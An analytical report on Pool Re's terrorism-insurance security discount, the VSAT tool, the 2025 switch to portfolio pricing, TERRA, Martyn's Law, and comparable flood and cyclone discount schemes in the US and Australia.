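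Self-assessment still had advantages. The police had far too few advisers to visit every large business, whereas an online tool could serve any number. Privacy also gives people who want to find their weaknesses a reason to answer honestly. The clothing retailer Next told Pool Re that VSAT had shown its team what it was doing well and what it needed to improve. If a company deliberately lied to its insurer about its security, the insurer might later refuse to pay a claim.

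But the tool worked best as a private check-up when a company admitted every weakness, and tying a discount to the answers gave the company a reason to hide them. Pool Re could have kept the check-up private and asked for evidence only from businesses that wanted the discount. For a business at the £50 million threshold, however, the discount was so small that a single site visit could have cost more than the business saved.

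### What the discount could pay for

A company with a terrorism premium of £100,000 would save £10,000 a year from a 10% discount, or £30,000 over the three years of a certificate. The discount alone would justify a security measure financially only if the measure cost less than £30,000 over those three years.

But £100,000 is a very large terrorism premium. At the 0.006% tariff rate that applies outside the more expensive zones, it covers about £1.7 billion of property. A business that only just met the threshold for VSAT would save far less.

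| Property insured | Annual premium | Saving per year at 10% | Saving over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million outside the expensive zones, at 0.006% | £3,000 | £300 | £900 |
| £50 million in central London, at 0.03% | £15,000 | £1,500 | £4,500 |
| About £1.7 billion outside the expensive zones, at 0.006% | £100,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 |

These figures use property rates from before October 2022 and leave out cover for lost trade (business interruption). The tariff cut that month probably reduced the saving in the first row to about £240 a year. At the 2020 rate of 0.017%, £10 million of business interruption cover cost £1,700 a year, so a 10% discount saved another £170 a year.

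Guards are one of the easier measures to cost. The National Living Wage, the legal minimum for workers aged 23 and over, was £9.50 an hour from April 2022, so a guard working 40 hours a week cost at least £19,760 a year before employer's taxes and holiday cover. The £10,000 saving would pay for about half a year of that guard's work, the £1,500 saving in central London for about four weeks, and the £300 saving for less than one week. Equipment was often unaffordable too. Pool Re's guide warns that machines for scanning bags and post are costly, take up a lot of space and need trained operators.

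The discount covers more of the cost of plans and training. In City Security Magazine, Matt Telfer-Maleary, a Pool Re consultant, listed several measures that most businesses could afford, such as writing a security plan, putting one person in charge of security and testing emergency procedures. The police also ran Project ARGUS, a series of free exercises that took participants through a simulated attack in about three hours. Sending ten minimum-wage employees would cost £285 in working time, nearly all of the £300 saving.

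Cheap steps like these usually didn't earn the discount, though. Telfer-Maleary wrote that typically only larger organisations with "sophisticated measures in place" could achieve it. A company that already had those measures could save £30,000 by filling in a questionnaire, but one that had to add guards and equipment to qualify would usually spend much more than it saved.

The discount could still justify a security investment that had other benefits. Suppose new access controls cost £40,000 and would prevent £15,000 of theft over three years, which is not enough for the company to buy them. If they also raised its score to the pass mark and saved it £30,000 in premiums, the total benefit would be £45,000, more than the cost. For a business with £50 million of property outside the big cities, the extra £900 would change the decision only if the other benefits already nearly covered the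 cost.

All of this assumes that the insurer passed on the whole credit. Pool Re advertised "a 10% discount on insurance premiums" in its leaflet, but the credit applied only to the reinsurance premium. If an insurer charged its customer £110,000 and owed Pool Re £100,000 of that before the credit, passing on the full credit would save the customer £10,000, or about 9%. If the insurer kept half of the credit, the customer would save £5,000. JLL reported that its landlord client got a discount on its terrorism premium, but didn't say how large it was.

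## What is known about uptake and effect up to 2025

There is little evidence on how the discount worked in practice. A business could use VSAT without passing, or pass without improving its security, and better security might not reduce Pool Re's claims. The best figure on use is a single growth rate. The only evidence on passing is one consultant's impression, and the only evidence that businesses changed anything is a few testimonials and Pool Re's own statements. There is no evidence that losses fell, and there were too few attacks to show whether they did.

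### How many businesses used it

According to Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025), the number of businesses using VSAT had risen by 40% by March 2024. Pool Re gave no starting number, so it is unclear how many businesses this added. The rise may cover one year or two, because the figure comes from a list of progress on a plan that began in 2022, and the same list includes a board decision from December 2022.

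Pool Re was less specific about other years. Its *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes VSAT and the 7.5% discount but not how many businesses used the tool, and states that readers need no additional performance indicators to understand the company. Its *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023) lists an increase in users among the period's achievements but gives no number. The list for 2024–25 does not mention VSAT. For the police route, the closest figure to a count is the 800 businesses that Insurance Post mentioned in June 2015, four months before applications opened.

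A proper count of the discounts may exist in earlier annual reports or in the papers of the scheme review that ended in 2022, for which Pool Re supplied data to the Treasury. Pool Re should have been able to produce one, because somebody had to work out every discount. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) explains that until April 2025 members priced each property under Pool Re's rules and declared the premiums every quarter.

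Without a count of certificate holders, one can calculate only the maximum premium that Pool Re gave up. It received £263.3 million from members in the year to March 2025. If every policyholder had been getting 10% off, the full price would have been £292.6 million and the discount would have cost £29.3 million. The true cost must have been far lower, because most businesses had too little property to qualify. If certificate holders accounted for 5% of the premium received (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the discount would have cost about £1.5 million a year, half of it from the Treasury's share.

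Changes in Pool Re's premium income don't help estimate the total value of its security discounts. Pool Re cut its rates by an average of 14% in October 2022, but its premium income fell by only about 6%, from £279.4 million in 2021 to £262.7 million in the year to March 2024. Rising property values probably explain part of the difference. A discount that reduced premium income by £1–2 million would be too small to detect among changes of this size.

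### Who earned the discount

The 40% figure covers everyone who used the tool, whether or not they passed. The best clue to who passed is a remark by Matt Telfer-Maleary, the Pool Re consultant, that typically only larger organisations with sophisticated measures achieved the discount. If he was right, many of the organisations that achieved it were probably secure before they filled in the questionnaire.

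Businesses that already met the standard could collect the discount for a few hours' work, while others first had to pay for better security. Suppose 100 businesses each pay a terrorism premium of £10,000, 20 of them already meet the standard, and Pool Re offers 10% off. All 20 apply, and five of the other 80 improve enough to pass. Pool Re now gives up £25,000 a year, £20,000 of it to businesses that have changed nothing. Spread over the five businesses that improved, the discounts cost Pool Re £5,000 a year per improvement, although each of those businesses receives only £1,000.

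The £20,000 may still be useful. If the 20 secure businesses are less likely to suffer a large loss, they were paying too much under the old flat price, and some might have dropped their terrorism cover or bought it outside the pool. The discount also gives them a reason to maintain their security. But to measure how much safer the discount had made its policyholders, Pool Re would have to exclude those 20 from the calculation.

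The businesses with the most to learn about handling a crisis probably couldn't earn the VSAT discount. Pool Re's consultation document *Potential to re-integrate terrorism as a standard peril in SME insurance products* (2025) noted that many small business owners admitted having no plans for managing a crisis or recovering from a disaster. Pool Re also analysed the small-business policies of three large members and found that about 80% of the policies by value had less than £5 million insured, a tenth of the minimum for the discount.

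### Whether anyone changed anything

Pool Re's case for VSAT included benefits besides the discount. At the launch in 2018, its chief underwriting officer, Steve Coates, told Insurance Journal that raising awareness of terrorism was central to Pool Re's strategy, and that the tool would let businesses compare their approach with a benchmark. The tool could plausibly help even without a discount, because a company that has never considered where its staff would go during an attack may learn something from being asked.

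The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from clients quoted on Pool Re's website. The retailer Next combined data from several sites and expected the continuing work to "ultimately improve our risk management", with a very high return on the investment. JLL's landlord client came to understand thoroughly how well developed its terrorism planning was. These clients evidently found the exercise useful, but Pool Re chose whom to quote, and Next described an improvement it expected, not a measure it had taken.

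Pool Re makes a stronger claim for its consultancy, whose specialists wrote nine detailed reports for large policyholders in the year to March 2025. It says the reports increased security but doesn't list the measures that followed. If the claim is right, it is better evidence for expert advice than for self-assessment or a discount, because each report was an individual study by experts.

Businesses also had other reasons to improve their security. The attacks of 2017 had shown how vulnerable crowded places were, and the government was preparing Martyn's Law, on security at public venues, which Parliament passed in 2025. Use of VSAT grew by 40% around the time that Pool Re raised the discount, simplified the questionnaire and held briefings on the coming law, and any of these could account for the growth.

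Pool Re could have tested its case with fairly simple data. If a business took the questionnaire more than once, comparing its scores would show which parts of its security it believed had improved. But self-reported scores can also rise because a manager has learned which answers earn points, so someone would have to check a random sample of sites in person.

Pool Re could have used its £50 million threshold to separate the effect of the discount from that of greater awareness. A business with £49 million of insured property could use VSAT but couldn't earn the discount, while a very similar business with £51 million could do both. If the discount had an effect beyond that of awareness, businesses just above the threshold should have used VSAT more and improved their security more than those just below it. Central London would be the best place to try this, because the discount was worth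 most there.

Pool Re could also have invited a random half of users to one of its free workshops and inspected both halves a year later. That would have tested whether the advice led to real changes, without waiting for an attack.

### Why claims cannot settle the question

Pool Re counted 13 certified events in June 2017, the year before it launched VSAT, and still counted 13 in March 2025. The total it had paid barely changed between those dates. (Another Pool Re document counts 17 attacks, but the annual reports from 2021 onwards give 13.) Pool Re therefore apparently had no new certified losses to learn from during the seven years VSAT was in use.

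Claims had been low since the late 1990s, long before Pool Re offered any discount for security, so it would be a mistake to credit VSAT with keeping them low.

A fair test of whether certified businesses suffer fewer attacks would take many years. Suppose 1,000 businesses have certificates and 1,000 similar businesses don't. Each business without a certificate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a damaging attack in any year, and good security halves that chance. The two groups together would expect 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years. They would have roughly a one in three chance of suffering no attacks at all during the seven years that VSAT was in use.

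One attack would provide almost no evidence of whether the certificates work. The chance that it hit a business without a certificate would be two in three if they worked and one in two if they were worthless. An 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard would require about 70 attacks, which would take more than 450 years at 0.15 attacks a year.

Real claims would be harder still to interpret. A single bomb can damage dozens of neighbouring buildings, so 50 claims may come from one event and give a researcher little more information than one claim would. Losses also vary enormously in size. Bishopsgate accounted for about 40% of everything Pool Re had paid, so the average loss over any period depends mainly on whether an attack like that occurred in it.

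The businesses with certificates and those without would also have to be equally attractive to attackers. Stadiums and railway stations often have good security because they are likely targets, so businesses with certificates might suffer more attacks than those without, even if every security measure worked. In 2024–25 Pool Re reviewed its "Top 200" largest policyholders using a new method that scores sites by terrorists' intentions and capabilities instead of property value. Scores like these would help a researcher compare sites that are similarly attractive to attackers, but the small number of attacks would still limit the comparison.

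The Treasury certified a March 2026 attack on a north London synagogue, in which three ambulances were set on fire, as an act of terrorism, according to Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026). By then Pool Re had abandoned the tariff to which it had applied the discount.

Engineers can test how well a measure limits the damage from an attack, for instance by setting off explosives in front of laminated glass. But these tests can't show how many attackers a barrier would deter or send elsewhere.

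### What small firms did when cover got cheaper

The most direct evidence on price comes from a different discount. Since 2015, Pool Re's members had been able to offer small firms reduced rates for terrorism cover. In February 2025, Pool Re wrote that this had made little difference to take-up, which it put at about 4%. Firms did not have to improve their security to get the reduced rate, so this evidence about their response to cheaper insurance can't show how they would respond to a reward for better security.

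Even the evidence on price is limited. The 4% seems to come from a 2022 study by the Federation of Small Businesses, so it was already about three years old. If the study came before October of that year, it can't show whether Pool Re's large rate cut that month attracted new buyers. Pool Re's statement also included no figure for take-up before 2015. Members were free to set their own prices, so some may never have passed on the reduced rates.

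Other estimates are similar. BIBA put take-up of terrorism insurance among small and medium-sized firms at under 3% in 2022, and Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, said in 2026 that around 95% of them had none. These figures come from different sources and are too rough to show a trend, but they make it unlikely that the reduced rates had brought in many new customers.

Price may not have been the main obstacle. In the consultation, Pool Re asked why small firms didn't buy terrorism cover even though the premium might be only £50 or £100. A 20% discount on a £100 premium would save £20 a year, and an owner who had never discussed terrorism with a broker wouldn't hear about the discount. Pool Re also asked how many small firms had such discussions, which suggests that it didn't know.

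Many owners also thought they were already covered. Members told Pool Re that some policyholders still believed this after a loss. No discount would persuade these owners to buy cover they think they already have. Pool Re instead proposed that insurers include terrorism in small firms' standard policies, and in 2026 it began offering members an incentive to do so.

The businesses that could earn the VSAT discount were far larger than a café and had already decided to buy terrorism cover. Many probably had a broker or a risk manager who would notice a saving of £10,000. They could easily have responded more strongly to a discount than a café owner would. But a business at the threshold outside the big cities would have saved only about £300 a year, which a company of that size might overlook as easily as a café overlooks £20.

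## Portfolio pricing, the Treasury's aims and the new assessment tool, 2025 to 2026

The loss mitigation credit was a discount on the tariff, which Pool Re stopped using on 1 April 2025. Each member now pays one annual premium for all the terrorism risks it passes on to Pool Re. The change came from a Treasury review mainly about who should bear terrorism losses and how many businesses had cover.

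### What the Treasury wanted

The Treasury reviews Pool Re every five years, and the latest review ended in March 2022. According to Pool Re's Scheme Guide, the review produced two aims for Pool Re: to return terrorism risk to private insurers, and to create conditions in which more businesses, especially small ones, would have cover. *Pool Re expanding UK terrorism insurance coverage*, from Moody's, adds that the Treasury agreed to keep its unlimited guarantee only if Pool Re found ways to return risk. Moody's works with Pool Re on its risk modelling, so it was well placed to know.

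Pool Re and the Treasury wrote a five-year plan, which members approved on 18 March 2022. Pool Re (2026) lists the plan's five objectives: to modernise the reinsurance, return risk to the market, get more small firms covered, look at clarifying the legal definition of terrorism, and develop Pool Re's consultancy and its work on reducing risk.

Security was therefore part of the plan, but Pool Re has mostly pursued it without using price. It works with the Home Office on projects to make attacks less likely. It has also put 1.7% of its £7.4 billion fund, about £126 million, into venture capital funds that back security technology. If a company backed by those funds builds a better detector, it could protect people in buildings with no terrorism insurance, where a premium discount can't apply.

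Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, wrote in the 2025 annual report that the company's success depended largely on how much terrorism risk its members felt able to hold themselves. A discount for installing bollards does little to increase the amount of risk they feel able to hold.

### One price for a whole portfolio

The tariff priced each building separately. Reinsuring two office blocks on the same street in the City of London cost twice as much as reinsuring one. Yet a single bomb could wreck both, while two blocks in different cities would almost never be damaged together. Pool Re told members in 2024 that the tariff ignored this build-up of risk and didn't help them work out how much each new building added to their potential losses.

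Under the new scheme, Pool Re runs each member's whole portfolio through a risk model once a year, on a calendar set out in the Scheme Guide.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June | The member takes a snapshot of the policies in force |
| By 15 August | The member sends Pool Re an annual exposure return, listing what it insures and where |
| September | Pool Re's chief underwriting officer decides the total retention for the scheme and a figure for each member |
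| October and November | Pool Re calculates and confirms each member's minimum retention |
| 1 April | The new contract begins, and the member pays its premium in four instalments over the year |

A member's minimum retention depends on its share of the scheme's premiums. For example, a member that paid £5 million out of £250 million has a 2% share. If the scheme's total retention is £300 million, that member's minimum is £6 million, unless the chief underwriting officer has set a higher figure. The member can choose to retain more than the minimum and pay a lower premium.

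For example, suppose a member insures 500 shops and 50 office blocks. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that an attack does £5 million of damage to one shop, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a bomb does £60 million of damage to one office block. If the member's retention is £7.5 million, it pays for all the damage to the shop and the first £7.5 million of the damage to the office block. The average yearly costs are as follows, ignoring the small chance of both attacks in one year.

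| | Retention of £7.5 million | Retention of £15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Member's expected loss | £57,500 | £65,000 |
| Pool Re's expected loss | £52,500 | £45,000 |

The member takes on £7,500 a year of Pool Re's expected loss by doubling its retention, so Pool Re can charge less. Pool Re's actual premium also has to cover its costs, including what it pays the Treasury and its own reinsurers.

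Pool Re then applies what it calls a smoothing mechanism to maintain pooling and prevent sudden jumps in price. The guide doesn't give the formula, but smoothing means that a member's premium doesn't exactly follow its modelled risk.

Members have responded to the new terms by keeping more risk. Pool Re's 2026 report puts their combined retentions at £275 million before the change, £452 million after it, and £536 million at the first renewal in April 2026. Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re to offer discounts to insurers who bundle terrorism* gives a lower figure for the first year, £400 million, against a minimum of £275 million. On either figure, members chose to keep at least £125 million more than they had to.

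Pool Re (2025) also promised members more flexibility in pricing terrorism cover for their own customers. Members could already depart from the tariff under the previous rules, but most used it as a starting point because it gave them a reinsurance cost for every policy. Now a member gets a single reinsurance cost for thousands of policies and has to decide how to divide it among them.

### How a safer building could still affect the price

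Suppose the owner of one of the 50 office blocks fits stronger glass, which would cut the bomb damage from £60 million to £50 million. The chance that the bomb hits this block is 1 in 50,000 a year, so the glass saves an average of £200 a year. Pool Re gets all of that saving, because the member would still pay its full £7.5 million if the bomb hit.

Under the tariff, an owner with a VSAT certificate didn't need anyone to work this out. The member took 10% off the reinsurance premium for that owner's property, and could pass the saving on. Under portfolio pricing, the £200 has to get through several stages before the owner sees any of it:

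1. The owner tells the insurer about the glass.
2. The insurer includes it in the exposure return.
3. Pool Re's model turns the information into a smaller expected loss.
4. The reduction, about 0.4% of Pool Re's expected loss on the portfolio, survives the smoothing.
5. The insurer works out which customer caused the reduction and lowers that customer's premium.

The second and third stages are the most doubtful. The Scheme Guide's instructions for the return cover postcodes, insured values, the length of cover for lost trade and limits on claims, but don't mention glass, guards, barriers or VSAT results. A member could describe a building's security in the return's last two columns, which are free for any extra information it thinks relevant. But the guide says only that the model prices "the nature of each Member's risk" and the retentions the member chooses. It doesn't say whether anyone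 would use such a note.

The model therefore seems to take no account of security at individual sites, though this isn't certain. Pool Re could, for example, be adjusting its figures for a few very large properties. It had the means to do so, since Pool Re's *Building resilience against terrorism risk* (2024) offers studies that use computer modelling to estimate the damage from a credible worst-case attack on a particular site. Such a study could quantify the benefit of the stronger glass.

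Even if the model did count the glass, it probably wouldn't affect the price until the next renewal. Pool Re doesn't normally change a member's premium during the year unless its exposure changes materially, and the guide's example is a change of more than 25%. New glass in one building barely alters the insured value.

Pool Re clearly still takes account of one kind of information about a single site, which is any limit on what a policy will pay. Members report these limits, and the guide still has a table of discounts for them. A site insured for £150 million with a limit of £90 million, or 60% of the value, gets 7.5% off. A limit of between 55% and 59% gets 10% off, the same discount that a VSAT certificate earned. So Pool Re can still reward something at one address under portfolio pricing, though a limit is far easier to price than good security.

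The higher retentions give insurers their own reason to care about security. If one of the 500 shops in the example halves the damage it would suffer, the average saving is £50 a year, all of which goes to the insurer because the loss is below its retention. The insurer could offer the shop a lower price without involving Pool Re. A £15 million retention would also give the insurer a larger stake in protecting the offices from attacks that do between £7.5 million and £15 million of damage.

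This is unlikely to do much for a single customer, since £50 a year would not pay for an inspection, but it might matter more for an owner with hundreds of sites. Pool Re has moved in the opposite direction on one growing kind of loss, trade lost without any damage. In the year to March 2026 it cut its rate for this cover by 60% and lowered the amount of these losses that members must bear themselves, because terrorists had moved from large bombs towards attacks on people. Insurers will find the cover easier to sell, but they now have less to gain from preventing the closures it pays for.

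### What became of the 10% credit

Pool Re's August 2024 brochure still advertised the credit, which gave 10% off to organisations that met the criteria. By April 2025 the tariff was gone. The Scheme Guide, which replaced the old underwriting manual, does not mention the credit or VSAT, and its table of discounts covers only limits on claims.

That doesn't prove Pool Re ended the credit on 1 April 2025. The guide is not legally binding, and it describes its table as the discounts members can apply without asking Pool Re first, so others may have been available on request. Neither the guide nor the announcement of the new scheme gives a closing date.

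A copy of Pool Re's VSAT page stored in June 2025 offered 10% off for three years, but this is weak evidence that the credit was still available then. The copy was on a web hosting address, not Pool Re's own site, and it looks old because the page on Pool Re's *Terrorism Reinsurance* at the same address gives the number of member insurers as more than 150. The figure is more than 140 in the August 2024 brochure and only "100+" in Pool Re's report for the year to March 2025.

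When the new scheme began, Pool Re returned more than £115 million to members for the months remaining on their existing policies and covered those months under the new portfolio premium. For example, if a business had earned its certificate in time for a policy starting on 1 October 2024, with a tariff premium of £100,000, the credit would have reduced what its insurer owed Pool Re to £90,000. The new scheme began six months later, halfway through the policy year, so Pool Re would have returned about £45,000 to the insurer.

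The business had been promised three years of discounts, a period that included the policies starting in October 2025 and October 2026. But there was no longer a tariff premium to discount by 10%. Unless Pool Re made a separate allowance in the portfolio price, an insurer that honoured the certificate would have had to pay for the discount itself. The guide's appendix on the move to the new scheme explains how to correct old premium errors, but the guide has no rule for unexpired certificates. It is unclear how insurers treated them.

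### TERRA, an assessment without a fixed discount

On 30 June 2026 Pool Re launched a tool called the Terrorism Risk and Resilience Assessment (TERRA). *Pool Re launches TERRA to help policyholders manage terrorism risk* (Wells, 2026) describes how it works. A business enters its portfolio of properties, and TERRA ranks the sites by the threat they face, based on Pool Re's view of what terrorists in the UK want to attack and are able to. The business then assesses its sites, starting with the most threatened. TERRA compares each site with protective security guidance from the police and the National Protective Security Authority, the government body that advises on physical security. It then gives an overall grade, recommendations and links to the guidance.

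The ranking should help a company with forty shops decide which to assess first. A shop beside a major railway station may deserve a careful assessment long before one on a retail park, even if the retail park shop holds more valuable stock.

The business can also download a pack of evidence for its insurer. The pack shows how closely each assessed property follows the guidance, whereas a VSAT certificate showed only that a company had passed. An underwriter who cares mostly about vehicle attacks could look for barriers and ignore the rest. But the business supplies the answers itself, and the reports of the launch mention no inspection, so the insurer would have to decide how far to trust those answers.

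The grade reflects how well a site follows official advice, not how much risk it faces. A famous landmark could follow all the advice and still be more likely to be attacked than a badly protected warehouse. To set a price, an insurer would need to combine the grade with the threat to the site and an estimate of how much each measure reduces claims. Pool Re had no such estimate when it set the 2.5% credit in 2015.

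In Pool Re's launch statement, Clementi said he believed TERRA would bring "greater recognition of effective risk management within underwriting discussions", which is a much weaker promise than a 10% discount. Neither Wells nor Professional Security, which also reported the launch, mentions a fixed discount or names an insurer that has agreed to charge less for a good grade. A business may still negotiate a better price, particularly if it's so large that several insurers want to cover it. But it can't work out the saving before it spends money on security, which it could do under the old credit.

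### A discount for covering small firms

Pool Re did introduce a new discount in 2026, but its purpose was to increase uptake of terrorism cover among small and medium-sized firms. Wells (2026), in *Pool Re launches new SME incentive scheme to increase terrorism cover uptake*, reports that from 1 April members could pay less for reinsurance if they made terrorism cover a standard part of their property policies for these firms. A member can do this for some or all of its portfolio. CIR Magazine's *Pool Re launches incentive scheme to boost SME terrorism cover* adds the condition that customers must not be able to remove the cover.

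The condition is meant to prevent adverse selection. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 small firms as customers and 40 of them buy terrorism cover, close to the 4% that Pool Re estimates for small firms generally. Those 40 might be mostly in city centres, with an expected loss of £50 each a year, while the other 960 are in quieter places, with an expected loss of £2 each. Covering everyone raises the total expected loss from £2,000 to £3,920 but lowers the average from £50 to about £4. If customers could opt out, the 960 might leave and the average would go back up.

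These numbers are invented, but Pool Re found a similar pattern in real portfolios. Its 2025 consultation reported that 88% of the small-firm policies it examined at three large members were in the two cheaper tariff zones. Pool Re concluded that adding many such policies might make little difference to its expected losses, and that it could therefore charge much less for each.

The consultation also shows why insurers might hesitate. In Pool Re's example, terrorism cover alone raises a customer's premium from £20,000 to £23,000. The customer may ask to have the cover removed and, on learning that it can't be, move to an insurer that leaves it out. Pool Re asked members whether to limit the scheme to firms with less than £5 million or £10 million insured, for which the extra cost would be small, or to set the limit as high as £50 million. It also asked whether compulsory cover would cause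 problems under the rules on treating customers fairly, and later worked out an approach with the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby, quoted in Insurance Times, encouraged members to take part in the scheme. But it had no results to report when Pool Re published its 2026 annual report in July. The chair, Angela Knight, wrote that members were still changing their computer systems. The chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, was still waiting for the first member to announce that it was making terrorism cover standard.

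The new discount avoids two weaknesses of the loss mitigation credit. Under the old credit, the insurer got the discount but the customer had to improve its security. Pool Re gives the new discount to the insurer for action the insurer itself must take, so the incentive works even if customers never see the money. The new condition is also easy to check, because Pool Re can read the policy wording without anyone having to judge whether a lockdown plan is good.

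But it gives businesses no incentive to improve their security. A café that has trained its staff gets the same cover on the same terms as one that has never thought about terrorism. If the cover costs them nothing extra, as Pool Re hopes, there is no terrorism premium to discount.

### What Martyn's Law requires

The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 takes a more direct approach to security. It is known as Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Parliament passed it in April 2025, and the implementation period runs until early 2027, according to Pool Re's 2026 report.

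The Act covers places the public visits, such as shops, restaurants, theatres, sports grounds, hotels and hospitals. It divides them into two tiers by the number of people who can reasonably be expected to be there at the same time.

| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People present | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| Procedures | Plans to evacuate people, move them to safety inside, lock the doors and tell them what is happening | The same |
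| Physical and other measures | None | Measures to monitor the site, control who enters, protect the building and guard sensitive information |
| Dealings with the regulator | Notify it of the premises | Notify it, and send it a document explaining the procedures and measures |
| Maximum fine | £10,000 | £18 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Events with at least 800 people and checks on entry also fall into the enhanced tier. Schools and places of worship stay in the standard tier however large they are. The regulator is the Security Industry Authority, which already licenses security guards and door staff. In both tiers, the duty covers only what is "reasonably practicable", so a village theatre need not take the same measures as a national arena.

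The Act applies to a different set of businesses from those that could earn the credit through VSAT. A pub with room for 250 people has duties under the Act but would never have had the £50 million of insured property that VSAT required. A £200 million warehouse that the public doesn't visit could have earned the credit, but it has no duties under the Act.

### Whether to discount what the law requires

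The case for a discount is weak for the standard tier. The law will require a theatre with 500 seats to plan for a lockdown, so a discount would change its behaviour only if it would otherwise not comply. The plan would also do little to reduce Pool Re's claims, because it protects the audience rather than the building.

The enhanced tier is less clear-cut, because barriers and entry controls can protect the building too. An arena that installs them should have lower expected claims, so it makes sense for an insurer to charge it less, whatever the owner's motive. But once nearly every arena has complied, the insurer should lower its ordinary price for arenas and charge more to any that fall short. This would have the same effect as a separate discount for compliance, and would be simpler.

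A discount is more useful for encouraging venues to go beyond the legal minimum. The legal standard, "reasonably practicable", leaves a wide gap between a venue that does just enough and one that does everything the police suggest. Gray said in the 2026 annual report that if the security industry were to create a rating system, with grades such as "excellent", underwriters could include it in their scoring. He thought this could influence individual decisions but did not expect it to change the market fundamentally.

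The law could also give insurers better evidence than VSAT did. An enhanced-tier venue has to explain its security in writing to a regulator that can inspect and fine it, and giving the regulator false information is an offence. An insurer that asked for the same document would have more reason to believe it than a questionnaire that nobody checked. The insurer would still have to read the document critically, because the regulator doesn't have to approve it.

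Another advantage of compulsion is that a law can require neighbours who share a risk to act at the same time. In the airline example, each airline was reluctant to pay for screening unless the other did too. The credit rewarded only those that volunteered. Martyn's Law requires neighbouring large venues to act, but not the offices and small shops between them.

A reward for security could add the most at those offices and small shops, because the law requires nothing of them. For a large office portfolio, an insurer could base the reward on a TERRA pack and a site visit. For a small shop, even a generous percentage of a £50 premium would be too little to notice, and free advice would probably do more. Professional Security reports that the police already offer some through an online tool, the Roadmap, which is for all kinds of premises, including those outside the Act.

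## What other discount schemes show about prices and protective measures

Pool Re's published record doesn't show whether its discount changed behaviour or reduced losses. Public schemes in the United States, Australia and the UK reward protection against floods, cyclones and hacking. These cause far more claims than terrorism, so the schemes' records should be more informative.

### Flood discounts for whole towns

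The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the US National Flood Insurance Program, which insures homes and businesses. Its Community Rating System lowers premiums in towns that do more about flooding than federal rules require, for example by restricting building on floodplains. A town earns points for this work, and the points determine its class.

According to FEMA's *Community Rating System*, 2,500 points put a town in Class 5, where policyholders get 25% off. Each further 500 points adds another 5 percentage points, up to 45% in Class 1. Class 9 earns 5% and Class 10 earns nothing. A town that narrowly misses a class still gets the discount for the next class down, unlike a business that narrowly missed the VSAT standard.

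The town has to prove what it has done. It applies to the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that works for FEMA and insurers. According to FEMA, ISO checks the points and visits the town, which must then confirm every year that it is keeping up the work. Later checks can change the class. St. Augustine, Florida, rose to Class 4 after a three-year check, which made most of its policies eligible for 30% off from April 2026, according to a FEMA letter (2025). Around Osceola's *Have flood insurance in Kissimmee?* reports that Kissimmee, also in Florida, rose from Class 7 to Class 5, which raised its discount from 15% to 25%.

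This design suits risks that neighbours share. A town council can restrict building upstream, which a single householder can't do, and everyone with a flood policy then pays less.

The weakness of FEMA's Community Rating System is that residents get the discount for work the council does. Philadelphia joined in 2026 in Class 7, with a discount of 15%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Philadelphia's acceptance into FEMA Community Rating System opens doors for discounts* gives the expected saving as $424,000 a year for the whole city. That helps residents and gives the mayor good news to announce, but it would not pay for much flood defence in a city of that size.

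Towns apply to the scheme and try to move up, so they clearly respond to it in some way. But a town can also earn points for work it was already doing, or move up by documenting its work better. To isolate the effect of the discount, a researcher could compare towns with similar floods and budgets but very different numbers of insured homes. If the discount matters, the towns where it saves residents more in total should earn more points.

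Points measure a town's activities, not its claims, so they don't show whether flood losses fall. If claims per policy were 30% lower in participating towns than elsewhere, the reason might be that those towns already had better planners before they joined. The comparison could also understate the scheme's effect, because the most flood-prone towns have the most to gain from a discount and may be the keenest to join.

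A better study would compare the change in each town's claims after it joined with the change over the same years in similar towns that stayed out, adjusting for rainfall and the number of homes on the floodplain. It would also need to account for towns that joined just after a terrible flood, because their claims would probably fall over the next few years even if they did nothing.

### Cyclone discounts for stronger houses

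The Australian cyclone pool resembles Pool Re more closely. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a public body that also runs the country's terrorism pool, has reinsured cyclone damage since July 2022, with a government guarantee of A$10 billion. Like Pool Re, it deals with insurers and lets them set their customers' prices. The law required insurers to join, whereas Pool Re had to persuade them.

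ARPC's *Cyclone Reinsurance Pool Statistics as at 31 March 2026* (2026) lists the main discounts for homes and the share of the pool's 3 million insured home buildings recorded as having each measure.

| Measure | Discount on the wind part of the pool's premium | Homes with it on record |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger roller door, on homes built before 2012 | 8% | 1.7% |
| Protection for all windows, such as shutters | 10% | 0.9% |
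| Roof tied down, on homes built before 1982 | 20% | 0.9% |
| Roof replaced and tied down, on homes built before 1982 | 30% | 0.7% |

ARPC based the rates on research into how much each measure reduces damage. It extended discounts to blocks of flats in April 2025 and to small businesses' buildings a year later.

The shares in the last column are low partly because many homes are too new to qualify for the roof discounts. They also depend on what insurers report. According to ARPC's *Cyclone pool fact sheet* (2025), an insurer may get the discount if the home has the measure and the insurer reports it. If the insurer never asks about shutters, a house with shutters looks the same in ARPC's data as a house without them.

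### Why few owners would act on the discount

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) monitored the pool until June 2026. *NIBA questions cyclone pool's wider impact* (Libatique) reports that, in the ACCC's consumer survey, the average cost was A$22,964 for a new roof and A$11,360 for cyclone shutters. Comparing these costs with ARPC's average premiums gives a rough idea of how long an owner would take to recover the money.

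| | Pilbara, Western Australia | Cairns, Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Average pool premium for a home building | A$2,324 | A$529 |
| Largest saving from shutters, per year | A$232 | A$53 |
| Years to recover the cost of shutters | 49 | 215 |
| Largest saving from a new roof, per year | A$697 | A$159 |
| Years to recover the cost of a new roof | 33 | 145 |

These savings assume that the whole premium is for wind and that the insurer passes on every dollar. Owners of some older homes may pay more than the average premium and save more. But even in the Pilbara, which has by far the highest average premium of any zone in the pool, an owner would wait decades for the savings to cover the cost of the work.

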